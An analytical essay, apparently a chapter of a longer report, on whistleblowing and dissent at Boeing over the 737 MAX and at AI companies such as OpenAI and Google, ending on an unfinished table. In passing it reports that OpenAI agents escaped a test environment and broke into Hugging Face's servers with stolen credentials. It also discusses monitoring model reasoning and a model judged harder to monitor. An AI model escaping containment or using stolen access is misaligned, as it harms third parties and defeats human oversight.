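Airlines save money if pilots can switch to a new model after a short computer course instead of simulator sessions. In a December 2011 contract, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million for every MAX delivered if Southwest's pilots needed simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so an FAA simulator requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on this contract alone. In 2014, two years before the FAA reached even a provisional decision, Boeing announced that existing 737 pilots would not need a simulator course.

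This promise affected how Boeing described MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, employees agreed to present it as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing agreed. On 30 March 2016, a few hours after managers approved the more powerful version, chief technical pilot Mark Forkner asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign.

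The House committee could not establish whether Forkner knew of it either, but his private messages suggest he did not. In November 2016 he told a colleague that MCAS now worked at low speed and was "running rampant" in the simulator, and added, "I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". He did not correct what he had told the FAA. His lawyers said the messages were about a faulty simulator, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him of fraud.

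In other messages, which Boeing released in January 2020, an employee wrote that the plane was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". Another wrote that they would not put their family on a MAX flown by pilots trained in its simulators. Many of these complaints were about the simulators, which had their own faults, so the messages are weaker evidence of doubts about the plane. The pilots who were scathing in private also worked toward the company's goal of avoiding simulator training. In 2017, Boeing staff persuaded Lion Air not to give its MAX pilots this training.

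### Questions about MCAS

Engineers asked about the weakness that later caused both crashes, and the House committee published their emails without naming them.

| Date | Question or concern | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2015 | An engineer who also represented the FAA asked, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA is angle of attack) | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | After a test flight on which MCAS kept undoing the pilot's adjustments, the same engineer asked for a closer look | Colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted the concern |
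| 15 June 2016 | An engineer asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty | A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately |
| 16 June 2016 | Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue | A colleague thought not, although a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabilizer far out of position |
| 22 June 2016 | A meeting reviewed the test flight and the effect of a false sensor reading | It found "No need to redesign to address this" |

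Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and repeated activation, and had decided that crews could cope using familiar techniques. That judgment was wrong, but they may well have believed it. In the emails, the engineers asked questions rather than raising firm objections, and they seem to have accepted the answers. A formal dissent channel like NASA's would have helped only if someone had still disagreed after the June meeting. Showing everyone at that meeting the ten-second test result might have helped more, since it contradicted the assumption they were relying on.

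### Curtis Ewbank and synthetic airspeed

Managers and engineers disagreed more openly over synthetic airspeed, which estimates a plane's speed from satellite positioning and other data in case the usual instruments fail. Boeing's 787 already had it, and Curtis Ewbank, an engineer who worked on cockpit systems, wanted it on the MAX. In February 2013, a technical pilot warned in an email that making it standard would probably jeopardise the aim of avoiding simulator training. A year later, an internal Boeing document recommended it for the 737 anyway, as one of eight changes meant to prevent pilots from losing control.

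Ewbank said that staff had raised the idea with managers three times, and that the managers rejected it because of its cost and possible effect on training. He filed an internal ethics complaint in 2019, after the second crash, and wrote that "the fear of retaliation is high". In a 2020 letter to a Senate committee, he recalled a manager arguing against the system in 2015 by saying, "People have to die before Boeing will change things."

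The general manager of the MAX program said he had not heard of the proposal until newspapers reported the complaint. Synthetic airspeed might not have prevented either crash. The House committee thought it could have given the Lion Air pilots another clue that a sensor had failed, but the Ethiopian pilots worked out what was wrong and still lost control. Even so, an ordinary technical review could not settle Ewbank's argument, because he had to persuade managers to risk a promise they were using to sell the plane.

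### Ed Pierson and the Renton factory

Ed Pierson was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembled the MAX. On 9 June 2018 he emailed Scott Campbell, who ran the 737 program, to say that 38 unfinished planes were standing outside, workers were exhausted, and schedule pressure was leading them to skip established procedures. He wrote that he was hesitant for the first time in his life about putting his family on a Boeing plane, and he recommended temporarily shutting down the production line.

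Campbell answered the next morning that quality came before schedule, but did not stop the production line. When the two met five weeks later, Pierson, a retired naval officer, said the military would have halted work for such problems. By Pierson's account, Campbell replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to raise production, from 47 planes a month to 52, and Pierson retired early that August.

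After the Lion Air crash he wrote to the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, and dealt with the company's lawyers. On 19 February 2019 he wrote to every member of the board, and none replied. The Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed less than three weeks later. The FAA interviewed him only after he testified to Congress that December. Muilenburg told Congress that Boeing had looked into the concerns and added quality checks.

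The House committee found no evidence that the factory problems Pierson described had contributed to either crash. But in January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Fortune (2024) reports that bolts were missing after repair work at Renton, the kind of mistake Pierson had feared. Because the blowout happened more than five years after his warning, it supports his general concern rather than any particular claim about planes built in 2018.

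### How delegated certification works

The FAA must certify every new airliner, but it has too few engineers to examine every part. For more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking as its representatives, as regulators in other countries do. A 2005 rule allowed it to authorise a company to run a unit of these representatives. In principle, the unit handles familiar and low-risk features, while the FAA handles those that are new or critical to safety. The representatives confirm that designs and tests meet the regulations, and the FAA reviews their work before it issues the certificate.

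In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the authority to approve the stabilizer's safety analysis, which covered MCAS, but delegated that to Boeing in December 2016. The Transportation Department's inspector general had already warned that the new delegation arrangement gave the FAA much less say in choosing the people who acted on its behalf.

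The Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew the plane better than any FAA official could, but they were judging their colleagues' work and sometimes their own. The House committee identified four episodes in which these representatives failed to pass on important information to the FAA. At least four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS, the plane's automatic flight-control software, activated unexpectedly. Another knew that a warning light meant to show when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes, and agreed to postpone the repair until 2020. Some of this conduct broke no rules, because the FAA did not require representatives to report every safety concern.

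A direct report to the FAA might not have been enough either. FAA managers had overruled their specialists in Boeing's favour on other design questions, including the MAX's rudder cables. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff in 2020, 34% cited fear of retribution as a reason employees did not report safety issues.

### What the representatives told surveys

Boeing surveyed its FAA representatives in November 2016, and more than 520 answered. Of these, 39% had perceived undue pressure, and four-fifths of that group had experienced it more than once. Of all respondents, 29% were concerned about what would happen to them if they reported it. Respondents mentioned workload, schedules and the confusion of serving both Boeing and the FAA.

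According to Bloomberg, Congress received the results from an individual, not in the documents Boeing had formally handed over. The survey covered several airliners, so it cannot show how much of the pressure came from the MAX. It also measured perceptions, and people with complaints may have been either more willing or more afraid to answer. When Congress asked about the 39%, Muilenburg replied that 97% understood the process for reporting pressure, which does not show that they felt safe using it.

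Boeing's figures were worse in 2019, when 44% reported undue pressure and 37% were worried about reporting it. An outside firm later surveyed the representatives for Boeing. Of those who answered, 49% thought that interference by managers had eased, 45% saw no change and 6% thought it was worse, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* adds that 24.1% still had some concern about retaliation. That is lower than in either earlier survey, although the questions may have differed and Boeing paid for this survey.

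### The law, the expert panel and the union

In 2000, Congress passed a law known as AIR21 to protect aviation whistleblowers. It originally covered airlines and their contractors. An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a safety violation has 90 days to complain to OSHA, which also handled the ExxonMobil scientists' case. OSHA can order reinstatement and back pay. Unlike the law the ExxonMobil scientists used, AIR21 does not let an employee take a slow case to federal court.

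In December 2020, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act explicitly extended this protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers. It also gave the FAA a say in appointing individual representatives, prohibited company supervisors from interfering with their work, and required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS to the regulator. These provisions address the MAX program's failures fairly closely, but the engineer who asked about the sensor in 2015 would still have had to decide that the answer was bad enough to take to the FAA.

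The act also ordered an expert review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel's report, published in February 2024, found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees. The panel also met staff who doubted that they could report problems openly without retaliation. After the crashes, Boeing had reorganised how its FAA representatives were managed. The panel thought that this had reduced opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish representatives through decisions about pay and layoffs. In its reply, quoted by Fortune, Boeing said it had "taken important steps to foster a safety culture" in which employees felt able to speak up.

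That April the engineers' union, SPEEA, was negotiating for a reporting program to run jointly with Boeing and the FAA. In a memo to members, the union wrote that Boeing's counterproposal would severely restrict the program and limit outside oversight of Speak Up, the company's reporting system (SPEEA, 2024). Members had told the union that they doubted Speak Up was really anonymous.

Later that month the union accused Boeing of retaliating against two engineers who represented the FAA. It said the engineers had insisted in 2022 on revising earlier engineering work on the 777 and 787 to meet new FAA guidance. According to the union, managers resisted for months and gave way only after the FAA backed the engineers, who then received poor performance reviews. Boeing said it had interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence of retaliation. It would not give its investigation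 report to the union, which filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board.

Without that report, outsiders cannot tell who was right. If the union's account is accurate, the engineers won the technical argument and had the regulator's support, but were still penalised in their appraisals, as the expert panel had warned could happen. However, they had an organisation that could press their complaint publicly, which few of the employed experts at Merck or Exxon would have had.

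### John Barnett and Sam Salehpour

Two of Boeing's best-known whistleblowers raised concerns about the 787 rather than the MAX. John Barnett, a quality manager at the company's South Carolina factory, retired in 2017 after about three decades at Boeing. He said that workers had left sharp metal shavings near wiring, that defective parts had gone missing and might be on planes, and that managers punished him for documenting such problems. The FAA confirmed in 2017 that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 defective parts and ordered it to take corrective action. Boeing denied retaliating against him and said it had dealt with the quality issues he raised.

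Barnett filed a complaint under AIR21 in January 2017. OSHA found for Boeing, and he appealed to an administrative law judge. He died in March 2024 in Charleston, where he was giving evidence for the case. Lawyers had questioned him for two days, and he was due to continue.

The police concluded in May 2024 that he had killed himself. His vehicle was locked and he had left a note. Many people online suggested he was murdered to stop his testimony, but no evidence of this has emerged, and he had already been making his allegations publicly for years. His family accepted that it was suicide and blamed the stress of how Boeing had treated him. They sued the company in 2025, and it later settled. The settlement did not establish that Boeing caused his death.

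Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2024 that Boeing had taken shortcuts when joining sections of the 787's fuselage. He said workers had left gaps that were too large and forced parts together, which could wear out the structure early. By his account, managers told him to be quiet, threatened him and moved him to the 777, where he found other problems.

Boeing called Salehpour's claims about the 787 inaccurate. It said it had found no fatigue in inspections of older planes or in a fuselage tested through 165,000 simulated flights, far more than a plane makes in service. These results are substantial evidence against an immediate danger, but they do not show whether workers followed the approved procedure, which was also part of his complaint, or how managers treated him.

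### The criminal case and Boeing's regained powers

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA officials who decided how much training MAX pilots needed. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing met certain conditions, and Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. The case rested on deception by two technical pilots, one of them Forkner, and prosecutors charged no senior executive.

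In May 2024, the department said Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper program to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, rejected the deal. The department made a new agreement in 2025, under which Boeing would avoid prosecution and pay or invest about $1.1 billion. O'Connor criticised the new agreement but held that he had no power to continue the case. He dismissed the charge that November, so Boeing has never been convicted over the MAX.

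The FAA could put more direct pressure on the company. After the panel blowout it limited MAX production to 38 planes a month, and it raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. In 2019 it had taken away Boeing's power to issue the certificate that allows each new MAX to fly. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue these certificates again in alternate weeks, and in July 2026 it restored the company's authority, as Werner reported in *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe* (2026).

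Earlier in 2026, Boeing paid the FAA a $3.1 million fine, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Boeing paid US$3.1 million fine to FAA over widespread safety violations* (2026). When the FAA proposed the fine, it said that a Boeing employee had pressed an FAA representative to approve a MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, although the representative had found that the plane did not meet the standards. The incident occurred between September 2023 and February 2024, about three years after Congress outlawed such interference. The fine is trivial for a company of Boeing's size, but the representative refused to approve the plane and the FAA found out about the pressure.

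Boeing said in April 2024 that employees had submitted over 500% more Speak Up reports since January than in the same period of 2023, and took this as evidence that they were less afraid to speak up. The blowout that January may also have prompted people to report faults they would previously have ignored. The number of reports does not show how many staff kept quiet or what happened to those who spoke up. In November 2026, the Transportation Department's inspector general opened an audit of how well the FAA oversees aircraft manufacturers, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*.

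## OpenAI: exit contracts, warnings and dismissals, 2023–2026

Unlike Boeing's engineers, the staff of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had no union or regulator to turn to in November 2023, but other companies were eager to hire them. That month nearly all of them threatened to leave together, and within days they forced the board to reverse a decision. Employees who later disagreed with managers acted alone or in small groups, and several lost their jobs.

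### The letter demanding Altman's return

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, and the directors' duty was to its mission of making AI benefit humanity, not to its investors. The directors gave the staff almost no further explanation. By 20 November more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Microsoft had promised jobs to all the staff. The next night the board agreed to reinstate Altman.

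The letter is an extreme example of Hirschman's point that the possibility of exit strengthens voice. But it was an odd kind of dissent, because the signers opposed the board while siding with the managers who set their pay and the investors who funded their work. An employee who signed despite thinking the directors might be right was conforming.

Many signers probably meant what they signed. They had worked under Altman during the company's greatest success, and the directors had given them little reason to change their minds about him. Even someone worried about safety could have signed sincerely, reasoning that the nonprofit board would have nothing left to oversee if the staff moved to Microsoft.

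Employees also had a financial interest in the same outcome. They expected to sell some of their equity in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and a mass departure would probably have ended the deal.

Employees also faced social pressure to sign. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had removed Altman, said on a podcast in 2024 that employees had come to believe they must choose between his immediate return and the company's destruction, and that many were afraid to oppose him. Toner had lost the fight and had reason to prefer this explanation, but anyone who held out became conspicuous as the share of employees who had signed passed 90%. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to remove Altman. Three days later he signed the letter and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. He may have changed his mind about Altman, or only about what removing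 him would do to the company.

The signatures do not show which of these motives employees had, because each would have led an employee to sign. Nobody held a secret ballot at OpenAI, as Daniels had at Chicago. So few people refused to sign that comparing employees who held valuable equity with recent hires who held little would reveal almost nothing. The signatories also never had to carry out their threat to leave. The letter is good evidence that the staff wanted the crisis to end with Altman in charge, but poor evidence of what they thought of his strategy.

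### Exit agreements and vested equity

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and AI governance researcher, resigned in April 2024. He had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was "fairly close" to AGI but not ready for what would follow. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what was considered appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

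Kokotajlo could say this because he had refused to sign the company's exit agreement, whose terms Vox revealed in May 2024. Much of an OpenAI employee's pay came as units that entitled the holder to a share of future profits and were earned, or vested, over several years. Departing employees had 60 days to sign a release. It contained a non-disparagement agreement with no end date and forbade them to reveal that the agreement existed. Under the company's documents, anyone who did not sign could lose all their units, including those already vested. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the occasional sales where holders could cash in their units.

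Non-disparagement terms are common when an employer offers extra severance pay in return. OpenAI instead threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. Kokotajlo's units were worth nearly $2 million, which he put at about 85% of his family's net worth. Brown and Williamson had used Wigand's medical insurance as leverage in much the same way.

The secrecy clause also misled outsiders. Former staff who signed could neither criticise OpenAI nor explain why they were silent, so their silence was no evidence of what they thought. Anyone who noticed it might have concluded that they had left on good terms.

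Within a day of the first report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so over an unsigned agreement. He said he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from 2023 that contained the provision and his signature. His signature made him responsible for the terms, but it does not prove that he knew about the provision, because chief executives sign many papers they have not read closely.

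Later that month OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units. It released them from non-disparagement terms unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Kokotajlo's refusal therefore no longer put his equity at risk, although he could not have known this when he refused. Former staff still had to keep OpenAI's confidential information secret.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

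OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024, the month Kokotajlo left. He belonged to the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up the year before to work out how people could control AI more capable than themselves. He described the dismissal in a podcast interview that June, and the blogger thezvi summarised the interview soon afterwards in *OpenAI #8*.

By Aschenbrenner's account, he wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was not protecting its technical secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with board members. Human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. Before his dismissal, interviewers asked him about his views on safety and security and about the superalignment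 team's loyalty to the company.

OpenAI's main official reason for dismissing Aschenbrenner was a leak. About six months earlier, he had sent three outside researchers a brainstorming document about preparing for AGI. He said he had checked it for sensitive material and that colleagues often sought outside comments this way. He said that when he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, although OpenAI had published a similar timetable. He also said someone told him that the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning".

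An OpenAI spokesperson said in July 2024 that the company appreciated his concerns but that they "did not lead to his separation". The spokesperson also disputed his description of the company's security.

Both sides accept that he sent the document to outsiders, but they disagree about whether it contained secrets and whether OpenAI would have dismissed him for sending it if he had never gone to the board. Employers often punish a second offence more heavily, so a manager could have taken the earlier warning into account in good faith. But if the warning was for giving directors a security memo, OpenAI was treating an appeal to its highest authority as misconduct, whereas NASA's procedure allows such appeals. OpenAI has not published the written warning or the notes of the dismissal meeting, which would show which account is closer to the truth.

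### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The signers argued that AI companies know much about their models' dangers that outsiders do not, and have only weak obligations to share it. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

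Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any AI developer to sign by name. Seven months earlier, hundreds of OpenAI staff had put their names to a letter supporting their chief executive. Fewer were willing to criticise the company, and the four who still worked there were evidently less sure that signing by name was safe.

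The signers asked AI developers to commit to four principles:

1. A company would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
3. It would let staff raise concerns in public as well as with those bodies, provided they protected trade secrets.
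4. It would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other channels had failed.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. An employee who misjudged this might publish details that helped a competitor or a criminal. The signers tried to limit this risk by asking for a trustworthy channel first, and accepted that staff should not release confidential information if one existed.

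OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and to its new Safety and Security Committee, led by board members. It had already largely conceded the first principle by dropping the exit terms. The hotline partly met the second, but callers had to trust the company to protect their anonymity, and it did not connect them to a regulator. Altman sat on the committee until September 2024, so a complaint about his decisions could have gone to a group that included him. The reply Axios quoted did not commit to the fourth principle.

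### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed an executive who led its product policy team. She had told colleagues she opposed the company's planned "adult mode", which would let ChatGPT produce erotica. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that KFGO relayed in February.

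The company also said that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Very little public evidence bears on this. A complaint of discrimination may be true, and an employer has to investigate it whatever the accused person thinks of its products. Outsiders can hardly check such a complaint, however, because the complainant and any witnesses have a claim to privacy. Aschenbrenner described the document he had shared, so readers could form a view of it. In her case, readers know only that she objected to a product, that a colleague accused her of discrimination and that she lost her job.

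### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

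On 1 October *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and he and Balesni also worked on the company's own investigation. Wang was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 2 October Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some of the material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

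On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and each posted a separate explanation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) is the fullest news report. Further details come from *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary Koch wrote with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah. They write as advocates who support AI whistleblowers and want outside regulation of AI developers. The three dismissed researchers describe quite different grounds for their dismissal.

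| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; the company told him this orally, not in writing | "Talking to METR was my job" |
| Balesni | He was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" | His job included work with other companies, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material |
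| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not act on her request to remove it; she opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes |

Balesni's work came closest to the company's strategy. AI models often write out their reasoning before they act, and staff can read it for signs that a model is about to do something harmful. Some ways of building models make this reasoning harder to read. Balesni said he had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on an agreement between companies to keep the reasoning readable. Koch and his co-writers point out that OpenAI nevertheless released a model, GPT-6 Astra, that the company itself had assessed as harder to monitor. In their letter, the three researchers denied being the source of a 1 September article in *The Information* about concerns over a technique used in Astra.

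Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond "the mandates of our jobs". They feared OpenAI would use the dismissals to end METR's work or restrict what outside auditors could see.

OpenAI responded on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), OpenAI denied that the decision concerned safety warnings and said it did not dismiss anyone for raising concerns. It said it had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed, but praised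 their willingness to challenge ideas. It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not describe the violations or link them to METR or Hugging Face.

### What would settle the dispute

Nobody disputes that the three worked on safety, that Korbak's job involved talking to METR, or that Wang had access to an executive's email. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and why the company dismissed them. Someone who broke a rule can still be a victim of retaliation if the employer would have overlooked the same breach by a less troublesome employee.

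The best evidence in Korbak's case would be his messages to METR, read alongside OpenAI's terms of engagement with METR and any instructions from his managers. METR could confirm what it received. Balesni's case depends on which versions of documents he sent out and who had approved the exchanges. Wang's case should be the easiest to check, because the IT department should have a record of her request and the email system should have recorded what she opened and when. OpenAI's suggestion of further misconduct can be judged only from its investigation file.

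The file would also show when the investigation began and what prompted it. OSHA relied on this sort of evidence in the ExxonMobil case, and also looked for other employees disciplined for the same offence. An investigator could likewise ask how OpenAI treated other staff who sent draft material to outside researchers. A company may have legal reasons not to publish a personnel file, but the three could consent to its release, or OpenAI could show it to an independent reviewer.

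Koch and his co-writers consider the timing significant. On 12 September Altman had called giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" a great idea. About two weeks later OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed a White House accord that committed companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals came two days after that. The sequence is embarrassing for OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of motive, because an investigation would probably have started before the accord. The commentary also suggests that OpenAI dismissed people for sharing information with evaluators. That claim rests mainly on what Korbak and Balesni say the company told them, and it does not fit the reason Wang reports. OpenAI's account is no better supported, because the company calls its policies clear but has not said which ones the three broke, or how.

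Whether any whistleblower statute would protect the three is uncertain, and a court case could in any event take years.

### Signs of a chilling effect

The three researchers wrote that OpenAI's communications about their dismissals were making current employees "afraid to speak". Wang warned colleagues that if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, "you could be next". These predictions come from people with a grievance, though they may still know the mood of their former colleagues better than any outsider does. Forlini reported that staff were still debating the dismissals inside the company, so at least some were willing to talk about them.

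OpenAI's refusal to give details could make employees more cautious even if the company had good grounds for every dismissal. Whoever succeeds Korbak as METR's contact has to decide how frankly to answer METR's questions without knowing which of his messages, if any, broke the rule, so the safest course is to say less. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by publishing an explanation of the rule, which would not require describing anyone's conduct.

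No published survey shows how OpenAI staff responded. OpenAI or an outside assessor could survey its safety staff anonymously about pressure and fear of retaliation, as Boeing did with its FAA representatives. The new contracts with assessors may offer another clue. If they allow less access than METR had in the Hugging Face investigation, that would show that one of the researchers' fears was justified.

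According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman at the end of October, asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI and to keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight existed. Such a letter from individual members does not oblige a company to answer. Waxman could do more for DeNoble because he chaired a subcommittee.

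## Petitions and resignations across AI companies, 2018–2026

The best-known successful employee protest at an AI developer took place at Google in 2018. The company had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. Thousands of employees signed a letter asking Google to end the contract and promise never to build technology for war, and several resigned. Managers at first defended the work but then decided not to renew the contract. They also published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms.

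The victory lasted until February 2025, when Google removed the pledge from its website, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. A former employee who had resigned over Maven said the company had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise.

In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, the kind of AI that chatbots use. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied that she would remove the names if Google met conditions such as telling her who had reviewed the paper. Otherwise, she said, she would arrange a date to leave. Google answered that it accepted her resignation, and it ended her employment at once.

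Gebru says that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned, that the paper ignored relevant research and that she had submitted it too late for a proper review. Her managers also objected to an email in which she criticised the company's diversity efforts to colleagues. Both sides agree that she set conditions and raised the possibility of leaving. She had proposed to discuss a leaving date, but Google set the date itself. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts the episode had raised among staff, but Google did not rehire her.

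### Military contracts in 2026

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI developers to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. In late February staff at Google and OpenAI published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse as well.

Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) quotes the signers as saying that the Pentagon was trying to "divide each company with fear that the other will give in". They thought this could work only if nobody knew where the others stood, so the list of signers was itself meant to counter it. The organisers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously. More than 200 people had signed by the evening of 26 February, and Fortune (2026) put the final number at nearly 900. That is less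 than 0.5% of the two companies' combined staff, although most of Google's employees do not work on AI models. According to The Decoder, more than 100 Google AI employees also wrote to Dean asking for the same limits. Dean had already voiced support for Anthropic's position.

Both companies signed with the Pentagon anyway. OpenAI's agreement led to staff dissent and a customer boycott, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its hardware and robotics work, left. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. When news of Google's deal leaked in April, close to 600 employees signed a letter against it, and the total later reached about 1,000. Google kept the contract and told staff that it "proudly" worked with the military. One researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Nolan that many colleagues had not heard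 of the deal.

Google had less reason to give way than in 2018. Several competitors had accepted similar terms, so a refusal would no longer have kept this kind of AI from the military. The government had also shown that it could penalise companies for refusing, by labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk and telling defence contractors to stop using its products. Layoffs across the industry had made employees more nervous about their jobs.

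### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI developers published a much more popular statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the U.S. government to support "an international effort" to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) points out that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

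A copy of the list made that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total was 1,324 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). An early count quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed.

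The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, several of its co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI endorsed the idea more cautiously, saying the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" if development accelerated enough. Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

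Most of Anthropic's signers were hardly dissenting, since they were agreeing with their employer's published policy. On 4 June, almost eight weeks earlier, Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause AI development. It is less clear whether Google and Meta staff were dissenting, because some of their senior colleagues signed but thezvi mentions no endorsement from either company. Although many executives signed, 267 of the first 1,134 signers were anonymous. They may have worried about their managers, strangers online, future employers or immigration officials.

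Some signers went further than their employers in comments on the statement's website. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development". Those comments are better evidence of dissent than the signatures, since OpenAI had not endorsed a ban.

The employee petitions also differ in whom they addressed:

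| Petition | Request to employers | Request to the government | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
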